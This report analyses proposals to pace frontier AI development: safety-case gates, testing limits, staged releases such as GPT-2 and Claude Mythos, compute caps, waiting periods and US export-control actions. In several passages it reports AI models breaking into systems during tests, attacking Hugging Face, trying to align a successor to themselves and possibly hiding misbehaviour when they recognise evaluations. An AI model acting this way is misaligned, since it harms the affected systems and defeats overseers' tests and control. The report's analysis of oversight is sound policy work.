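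If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for a year and a half, their combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. In the project's own illustration, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and the gate reduces this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project concedes that its limit is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight, and 1% a month is roughly 14,000 times that hourly rate.

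The project nevertheless considered this its best guess at the ideal system, because it would slow only what was risky. Limiting the compute that companies use for research gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the project would rather have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and the models can help with safety research. A gate also gives companies a reason to respond to risks more precisely than by slowing down. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the company could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing that model or by switching to a design whose reasoning people can read, even one that was ten times less efficient.

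The project acknowledged several weaknesses in its August proposal. A gate may not account for rivals stealing or distilling a model. It depends on accurate assessors, and companies will press them to report no problems. It may do little for long-term safety research. A hostile government could also use it to punish a particular company, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. For these reasons, the project listed the gate last of four options and recommended starting with simpler ones.

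By the end of November, one of the project's researchers was arguing against relying on such gates for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

Westover also raises the risk of theft. Even if a company recognises that its new training method would produce a model that is too dangerous, and never builds it, someone could steal the method and build the model anyway. A promise to stop later is less convincing to rivals and other countries than slowing down now. And a company has less reason to run tests in which its models might misbehave if it expects a bad result to force it to stop.

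Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to make judgement calls under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous work. METR's October review supports this worry, because the reviewers found the evidence badly lacking and still accepted the conclusion. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to check.

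The two posts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The August version would have measured the risk from everything a company does, including work on unreleased models, while Westover mainly criticizes a narrower check that blocks only dangerous deployments. The August version also listed theft and pressure on assessors. The posts differ mainly in urgency. Westover thinks the Hugging Face attack and recent break-ins at Anthropic show that full-speed development is unsafe, so governments should not wait for a science of risk assessment before slowing it. Westover would begin with cruder limits, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old in AI research, and develop that science in the meantime.

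### What tests miss

Both kinds of gate depend on tests, which can show that a danger exists much more easily than they can rule it out. The UK institute needed only 43 runs to catch Mythos 5 misbehaving, because the model did so in about a fifth of them. If a model misbehaved once in every 1,000 runs, testers would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 43. They would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Even then, a model that performed a million tasks could misbehave hundreds of times.

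More runs do not help if the model can tell the tests from real use. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a misaligned model could then behave well until its release. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with another of Anthropic's risk assessments, mainly because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its August report, because models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

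A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a computer that it would have left alone in real life. Anthropic told Congress that the four break-ins were best understood as a result of the faulty setup and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that explanation. Assessors will find it hard to interpret a simulated break-in if a company and its critics can't agree on what a real one shows about a model.

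Even a perfect test before release can come too late, because companies use their models internally first. In August Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A test required only before release would not have applied to it. If a model failed such a test, the company could withhold it from the public and still use it to build the next one.

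Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, but it runs this check itself. Calvin complains that one of the company's published safety frameworks has no binding rules on internal deployment, and that the company has dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

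A government could require testing earlier, before a company's own researchers start using a model. Outside evaluators would then have to be ready whenever a new version was, and the company would lose research time during every test. Some danger would remain, because someone has to run the model in order to test it. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so while being tested, not after being released for that purpose or put to work on research.

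## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

After testing a model, a developer can use a staged deployment, giving the model to successively larger groups and checking what happens before each expansion. The developer hopes to find problems while few people have access and it can still withdraw the model.

### From internal use to open weights

A cautious developer might divide a release into five stages. Few models go through all of them, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their best models.

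| Stage | What the developer learns | What it can still undo | What it should know before going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Almost everything, unless the model escapes or someone steals the weights | Staff can monitor the model and shut it down |
| Trusted testers | What the model can do without safeguards | Access, but not what the testers have learned | Skilled testers cannot reliably defeat the safeguards |
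| Selected defenders or customers | How useful the model is, and what people do with it | Access, but not the flaws they have found | Defenders have fixed the worst weaknesses, or safeguards keep attackers from exploiting them |
| General access | Rare failures and misuse among millions of users | Access, at a high cost to customers | The model would be safe enough with no safeguards |
| Open weights | What people build when they can modify the model | Nothing | |

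A developer can partly reverse even general access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a user who has found a flaw in a bank's software still knows about it after losing access, and a rival that has collected a million of the model's answers can still train on them.

The last step, publishing the weights, needs different evidence from the earlier ones. A developer that runs its own model can screen every request, but anyone who has the weights can skip the screening and train the model not to refuse. Evidence that the safeguards work therefore doesn't support publishing the weights.

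Developers seldom announce in advance how much evidence they will need before widening a release. A medical pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 has more explicit stages, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

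If the physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%, or below 0.6% after 500 cases without a serious error. That bound may be low enough for acne cream, where most mistakes are mild and easy to notice. But a frontier developer could learn very little from a sample this small about the chance that one user in ten million will build a biological weapon.

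### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each stage gave everyone access to a larger model, rather than giving more people access to the same one. OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could not take any version back.

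OpenAI used the nine months to have outside researchers study the larger versions. In a Cornell University survey, people found the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the next largest model's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

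The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably doesn't explain why no wave of fake news followed. In August 2019, before the full release, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own copy of the model, which took about $50,000 of cloud computing to train, and no wave of fake news followed that either. GPT-2 may not have been good enough to interest propagandists.

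### Claude Mythos in 2026

Seven years later, the danger was easier to demonstrate. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the aim as letting defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that Anthropic began adding more organisations in early June.

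On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a Mythos-level model, but it released one eighteen days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company's position had changed.

The public version, Fable 5, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the defenders received that day. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests. When they detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards in general, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

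In June the public could use most of the model's capabilities, but only the defenders could still use its hacking ability. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access to its strongest cyber capabilities, and other security professionals can apply for access.

### Did the defenders use their lead?

Security researchers usually give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, so the classifiers had to protect software whose makers were still within that period. The more important deadline is when attackers get a similar model without safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months, which would give defenders until about October or November.

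Mozilla was quick to fix flaws in its Firefox browser. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that more than 100 developers fixed 271 of them in a single version in about two months. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but those flaws still had to be fixed.

Results are worse for open-source code, which much of the world's software depends on and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports and 629 patches. The share of flaws patched had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Users may not have installed all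 the patches.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much harsher figure, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its comparison is unfair. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 includes only fixes with a particular status in Anthropic's public ledger, and that outsiders cannot see what companies like Microsoft fix in their own products. Most of the 37,966 findings are also unreviewed candidates that Anthropic has never reported to anyone, so no maintainer could have fixed them.

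One in eight is the fairer figure for open-source projects, but some of the reports are wrong. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports in one night and spotted no false alarms, but he runs the project alone as a hobby, and his own rules require him to fix and publish any known flaw within 24 hours.

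A few maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. More lead time would have helped them, but so would more people. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which suggests it expected finding flaws to be the hard part.

Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic by November. The restriction may have worked, or the flaws may never have been very useful to criminals. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools and the restriction achieved little. The radare2 case is some evidence against him, since the maintainer had already fixed everything that an OpenAI security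 tool found earlier in the year.

### Company rules for moving between stages

Anthropic decided for itself when Mythos was ready for the public. Since 2023 the large developers have published frameworks that are supposed to guide such decisions. A framework defines levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches each level.

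Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

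These frameworks have affected releases. Anthropic's policy led it to introduce its strong biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But companies have weakened their promises to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped and others carried on. It now publishes safety plans and regular risk reports instead.

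Amodei thinks good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a practice that attracts recruits, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and those companies then become more interested in it. The quick spread of the frameworks fits this theory. The retreat from the strictest promises fits the ordinary theory of competition at least as well, because a company gives up far more by promising to stop than by promising to publish a document.

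California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still decide what the frameworks contain and can change them if they publish their reasons.

### The model that stays inside

Releasing a model in stages slows the spread of its capabilities through society, which gives people time to patch software, train staff or write rules. It doesn't necessarily slow the arrival of the next model. Lotz reported that Anthropic has paused model launches as a voluntary safety measure, but a company's researchers can keep using a model while its launch is on hold.

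Delaying a launch may speed up a company's own research, because the chips that would have served customers can be used for experiments instead. The lost revenue eventually limits how many chips the company can buy. A restricted release can also hold back rivals that depend on copying, since they cannot distil a model they can't access.

By November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about the gap between their internal and public models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150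 years.

Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models. Others want them to keep their best models internal permanently and sell only products built with those models. Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes or sabotages its developer's work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since it involved a prototype that OpenAI had not released.

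The AI Futures Project would have companies let the public use a new model before their own researchers could use it to automate AI research, which reverses the usual order. It calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond. The public would at least know what the most capable model in use could do. But attackers would also get the model early, unless the safeguards held.

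### Unequal access and impatient rivals

Restricted access also gives some people an advantage over others. The first Mythos partners included JPMorganChase but no small banks, and nearly all were large American companies. A partner can find flaws in open-source code before competitors that use the same code do. Biologists who wanted Fable 5 for ordinary research got answers from a weaker model, while a small number could apply for the full version.

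Selective access is hard to avoid when the aim is to keep a capability from attackers, because nobody can reliably identify them in advance. But Anthropic does not have to be the one who chooses who gets access, and it has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Governments already influence the choice, as when US officials got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though officials can also have favourites.

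Even a short lead from staging is worth having if defenders can use it, although the other common complaint is that staging is futile because a less careful rival will soon release an equivalent model. A rival did so six months after GPT-2, and Anthropic itself expected many companies to match Mythos soon. Mozilla could make use of a short lead, but a volunteer with 372 bug reports needs either a much longer one or help with the repairs.

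## Can the speed of AI research itself be limited?

Restricting access to a finished model does little to slow the research behind the next one, so some proposals limit the research directly. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides the ways of pacing AI into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, used to improve models. Safety gates hold up development until a company meets a safety standard, for instance by presenting a convincing safety case. Speed limits cap how much progress can happen in a given period.

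Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a lasting slowdown would need all three types, one after another. He expects that politicians will soon want to slow AI development, whether or not anyone has worked out how. Without a workable method, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or two or telling chief executives that recursive self-improvement is banned. He argues that even AI enthusiasts have reason to support pacing, because slower progress gives defenders and institutions time to adapt, which makes a drastic crackdown less likely.

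### Limiting the compute that goes to research

A frontier company uses some of its chips to run finished models for customers, some to train new models, and many to run experiments to find better training methods. A compute allocation cap limits the share that may go to improving AI capabilities. The company keeps all its chips and can earn money with the ones it takes off research, so a cap should be easier to accept than a halt. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has already suggested moving some of Meta's compute from research to inference (running finished models).

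In August the AI Futures Project proposed limiting capabilities research indirectly, by setting minimum shares of compute for everything else. A company would spend at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, since the company would have no compute left for training. The project suggests this as a stopgap that the US government could impose with almost no preparation.

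Requiring a minimum amount of safety research gives companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to catch them, because a lot of research is both. To discourage mislabeling, the project would make companies publish all results from their safety compute, along with nearly all the code. A company that used that compute to find a better training method would pay the whole cost, and its competitors would get the method for free.

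Publication could also make the safety research less useful. Researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best code and algorithms for fear of leaking them, so the results might not apply to the models that matter most. The project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies misused all of it. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold particular details. If the arrangement produced safety research without much progress in capabilities, the government could raise the minimum to 25%.

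### Checking where the compute goes

In November the project published a more direct plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would cap capabilities research itself. The plan begins with "verified compute allocation disclosures". Each company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

The company produces these figures by logging every job that runs on its chips. The log records who started the job, the kind of work, the type of chip and how long the job used it. For some kinds of work, it also records the model, the data, and whether the output feeds back into training.

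A new chip can do as much in an hour as an old one does in several, so the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI classifiers and human staff then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Larsen and Dean define capabilities work broadly. It includes work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also includes experiments on algorithms, the generation and filtering of training data, and any internal use of models to help with these. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or in new racks that staff had not yet switched on.

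The company then publishes the totals. Larsen and Dean give an example, with columns for before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities research. Neither column adds up to quite 100%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
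| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Disclosure alone doesn't slow anyone down, but Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every kind of pacing would benefit from it. Without disclosure, a company could obey a restriction on most of its chips, break it on the rest, and leave those chips out of its reports. Verified figures would also let rivals believe a company that claimed to be slowing down.

### A setback that happens only once

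Suppose a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 15%. Its compute for that research falls by a factor of 64 / 15, or about 4.3. If its total compute triples every year, its compute for that research returns to its original level after log 4.3 / log 3 ≈ 1.3 years. The table sets the company's total compute in January 2027 at 100.

| | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
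|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Research compute at 64% | 64 | 192 | 576 |
| Research compute at 15% | 15 | 45 | 135 |

A fixed-percentage cap sets a company back by about 16 months but does not slow its progress after that. Its research compute still triples every year, so keeping the cap for ten years would not put it any further behind.

The setback would be shorter if total compute grew faster. It would be 2.1 years if compute doubled each year, and about 11 months if compute grew fivefold each year. If compute tripled each year, allowing just 5% of it for capabilities research, as in the August proposal, would cause a setback of 2.3 years. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which reduces the setback to 1.7 years.

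Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway self-improvement by AI, by about a year. This is slightly less than the simple calculation gives, likely in part because a company keeps what it learned before the cap began. If progress depends on all the research compute a company has ever used, the delay is about eight months after the first year, just over a year after the second, and approaches 16 months later on. Progress may also speed up faster than compute grows, because better models do more of the research, and a company would then make up a fixed loss sooner.

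A government that wanted to slow research year after year would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total amount of research compute. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable limits like these, such as caps that rise at a set rate. Nobody can know in advance exactly when extra time will be most useful, so a single pause is likely to come at the wrong moment. If a government let research compute grow by half each year instead of tripling, companies would fall about seven and a half months further behind where they would otherwise have been each year.

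A limit on the total would also address another weakness of percentage caps, which is that companies can do more capabilities research by buying more chips. Under a 15% cap, a company needs to own almost seven chips for each one it uses for capabilities research. The richest companies might find this quite affordable, because they can rent out most of the other chips or use them to sell inference.

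Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

### Making new models wait

Amodei would restrict how companies use their newest models instead of how they use their chips. Under his November outline, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen this wait substantially.

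Amodei calls this waiting period a speed limit, although it doesn't restrict how much capabilities can rise in a year. A restriction like that would depend on a reliable measure of capability, while a waiting period needs only a start date and some way to check what staff use the model for.

During the wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. If the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, 90 days of work with the old model would take 60 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 30 days. This table shows the loss for each new model.

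| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 72 days |

A waiting period therefore has little effect if new models barely help with research, and a large effect if each one is a big step towards full self-improvement. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept such a rule, since they would expect it to change little. Compared with a cap on research compute, a waiting period would allow faster progress while models are weaker and slow it more once they are powerful.

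The project's own version, from August, was much stricter. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a new model arrived every three months and each made research 1.5 times as fast as the last, researchers would always be using a model three generations old, and their work would go at about 30% of the speed the newest model would allow. The rule would also keep the newest models out of the training of their successors for longer, which matters because a capable but misaligned model could sabotage that work or train the next model to share its goals.

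### What the companies have tried

Anthropic's 14-day trial is far shorter than the waiting period Amodei wants the law to require, and staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the trial. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Some of those steps involve reassigning staff. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. Research depends on human labour as well as compute, so reassigning researchers also limits an input. This limit will matter less as models do more of the work.

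Amodei said no incident prompted the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

That is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two or three days, since customers might get the next model six weeks late even though the research behind it had hardly slowed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic would use the chips for post-training during the delay. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay.

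Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which were publicly traded by then, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delays to cost Anthropic much.

OpenAI also supports pacing in principle. Altman replied to Amodei's September essay that he agreed with it and that the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI. The blogger Manton Reece quoted the reply in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*. In the reply, Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access but did not mention a pause. He said elsewhere that OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face attack. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI in the autumn by about as long as Anthropic's six weeks, but gave no source. As with Anthropic's delay,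 the effect of an OpenAI pause would depend on whether experiments stopped too.

### Where the delay estimates come from

The estimates of how much time these measures would gain come mainly from the AI Futures Project. Its forecasting model simulates a feedback loop in which compute and labour lead to better training methods, better methods lead to more capable models, and those models then do more of the labour. The researchers estimate a policy's effect by comparing how soon AI reaches certain milestones with and without the policy.

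Lifland uses two milestones. The earlier is when AI matches the best people at AI research and can fully automate it, and the later is when AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
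| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

Lifland's figures for the waiting periods are generous. For the 60- to 90-day period, he assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. For the 14-day period, he assumes that Anthropic maintains it throughout rapid self-improvement, much more than the company has promised.

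The milestone dates are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's researchers also forecast when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, and their medians range from 2027 to 2030. The delays should be somewhat less uncertain than the dates, because errors that affect the simulation both with and without the policy partly cancel out. But the delays are also medians of wide distributions, so a figure like two or three days is less exact than it looks.

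A particular weak point in Larsen and Dean's estimate is how much progress depends on compute. A compute cap will gain less time than they expect if researchers can learn nearly as much from a few well-chosen experiments as from many, but it could gain more if they need large experiments to find out what works at full scale.

The project also has a clear position in this debate, since Lifland wants AI research to stop as soon as possible. Its low estimates for Anthropic's measures and high estimate for its own cap both suit that position. This doesn't make them wrong, but similar results from a group that opposed a slowdown would be more persuasive.

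### Getting around the limits

Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. The most obvious way is to relabel research. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact definition matters little as long as no other category of internal work can greatly improve capabilities.

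Their strict definition achieves this, but the cap would restrict some of the safety research that the extra time is supposed to make possible. Much alignment research also makes models more useful, so it would count towards the 15%.

A company could also disguise research as serving customers. For instance, it might sell model access to an outside firm that generates training data, then buy that data. Or it could train on its ordinary customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither. Larsen and Dean propose that companies report how much of the compute used to serve customers also contributes to training.

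Stored data is harder to deal with. A company that expects a cap can generate large amounts of training data beforehand and save its small research allowance for training. Even a complete pause might not prevent this stockpiling, and the August proposal lists it among the main pitfalls.

A limit on pretraining alone leaves companies free to do more reinforcement learning. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to running the model on practice tasks, and this can look a lot like ordinary inference to someone who sees only the chips. Larsen and Dean would therefore classify each job by its purpose. Auditors would need to see the company's internal records as well as its hardware.

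Better algorithms weaken a cap in the same way evasion does. A company that learned to get the same results with a third of the compute could do as much with 15% of its chips as it used to with 45%. The cap would slow such discoveries, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But they would presumably drop their least promising experiments first, so losing three quarters of their compute would slow their progress by less than three quarters.

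Waiting periods have different loopholes. Staff could use a new model for permitted safety work and end up with a better training method. A company could split one big advance into several small ones, none clearly significant. It could also give an older model better software and get some of the benefit of a new one. Auditors would have to look at what the new model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. It would drop the exemptions for testing and safety work if companies abused them.

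Some cheating would be tolerable. If a company with a 15% cap secretly used another 5% of its compute for capabilities research, its setback would shrink from about 16 months to about 13. Large-scale cheating would involve many employees, any of whom might report it. The project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections could be enough to enforce a customer minimum if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer to have auditors inside the companies as well.

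### Fourteen days

Häggström considers Anthropic's offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He now thinks his earlier analogy of a driver slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog was too generous, and that slowing to 85 would have been more accurate.

He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. A 14-day wait for each would delay that point by 84 days. He calls even this estimate optimistic, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits and because fewer than six generations may be left.

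The gain is smaller still if researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, six waits of 14 days delay research by about 28 days in total, very close to Lifland's estimate of four weeks for the later milestone. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by four to six months, also fairly close to his estimate. The agreement is partly luck, since both the six generations and the factor of 1.5 are guesses, but it suggests that Lifland's results do not depend on a peculiarity of the forecasting model.

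Häggström also objects that Amodei would adopt the longer waiting period only if competitors had to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei doesn't accept that Anthropic is on such a course, and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Lifland, who also wants far more than Amodei offers, views the 14 days more favorably. He calls the effect "non-negligible" and sees the trial as useful practice because Anthropic could find out how much its researchers depend on the newest model and whether they can keep safety work separate from capabilities work. The AI Futures Project made a similar argument in August. Its members disagreed about whether an aggressive slowdown would already be a good idea, but all wanted to start with moderate trials so that companies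 and governments would know how to do more later. Larsen and Dean expect legislators could write a workable law faster if companies had already built and tested a system for disclosing their compute.

Larsen and Dean also hope companies will copy one another's disclosures in a race to the top. Mowshowitz is sceptical of this strategy in general, because a company that sets an example by staying in the lead also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

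Häggström is right that two to four weeks would make little difference to anyone's safety, so the trial is worthwhile mainly if it leads to something longer. Other companies and legislators would learn more from it if Anthropic let the evaluators already working inside the company check whether staff kept to the 14 days, and published what they found. Publishing audited compute shares would be another useful experiment, and a company could do it without slowing down.

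## Have governments shown that they can restrain frontier developers?

A government can make a limit compulsory, unlike Anthropic's 14-day trial, which the company can end whenever it likes. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two frontier models from every customer within hours. This shows that a government can stop a release, but it is much weaker evidence that any government has a policy for doing so.

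### June 2026

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI companies alone. It began to change its mind in April, when Anthropic announced how good Claude Mythos was at finding security flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models.

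Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who may get it before the public does. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It might therefore not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking.

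The order rules out using this framework to create mandatory licensing, and it cites no particular statute. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration turned to export law. Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which users are foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

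The Commerce Department can immediately require a company to have a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department does not have to consult anyone or publish the letter. Under the same regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

These rules probably don't cover someone typing questions into a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Another rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls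 to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn it into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), the company replied that the workaround had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

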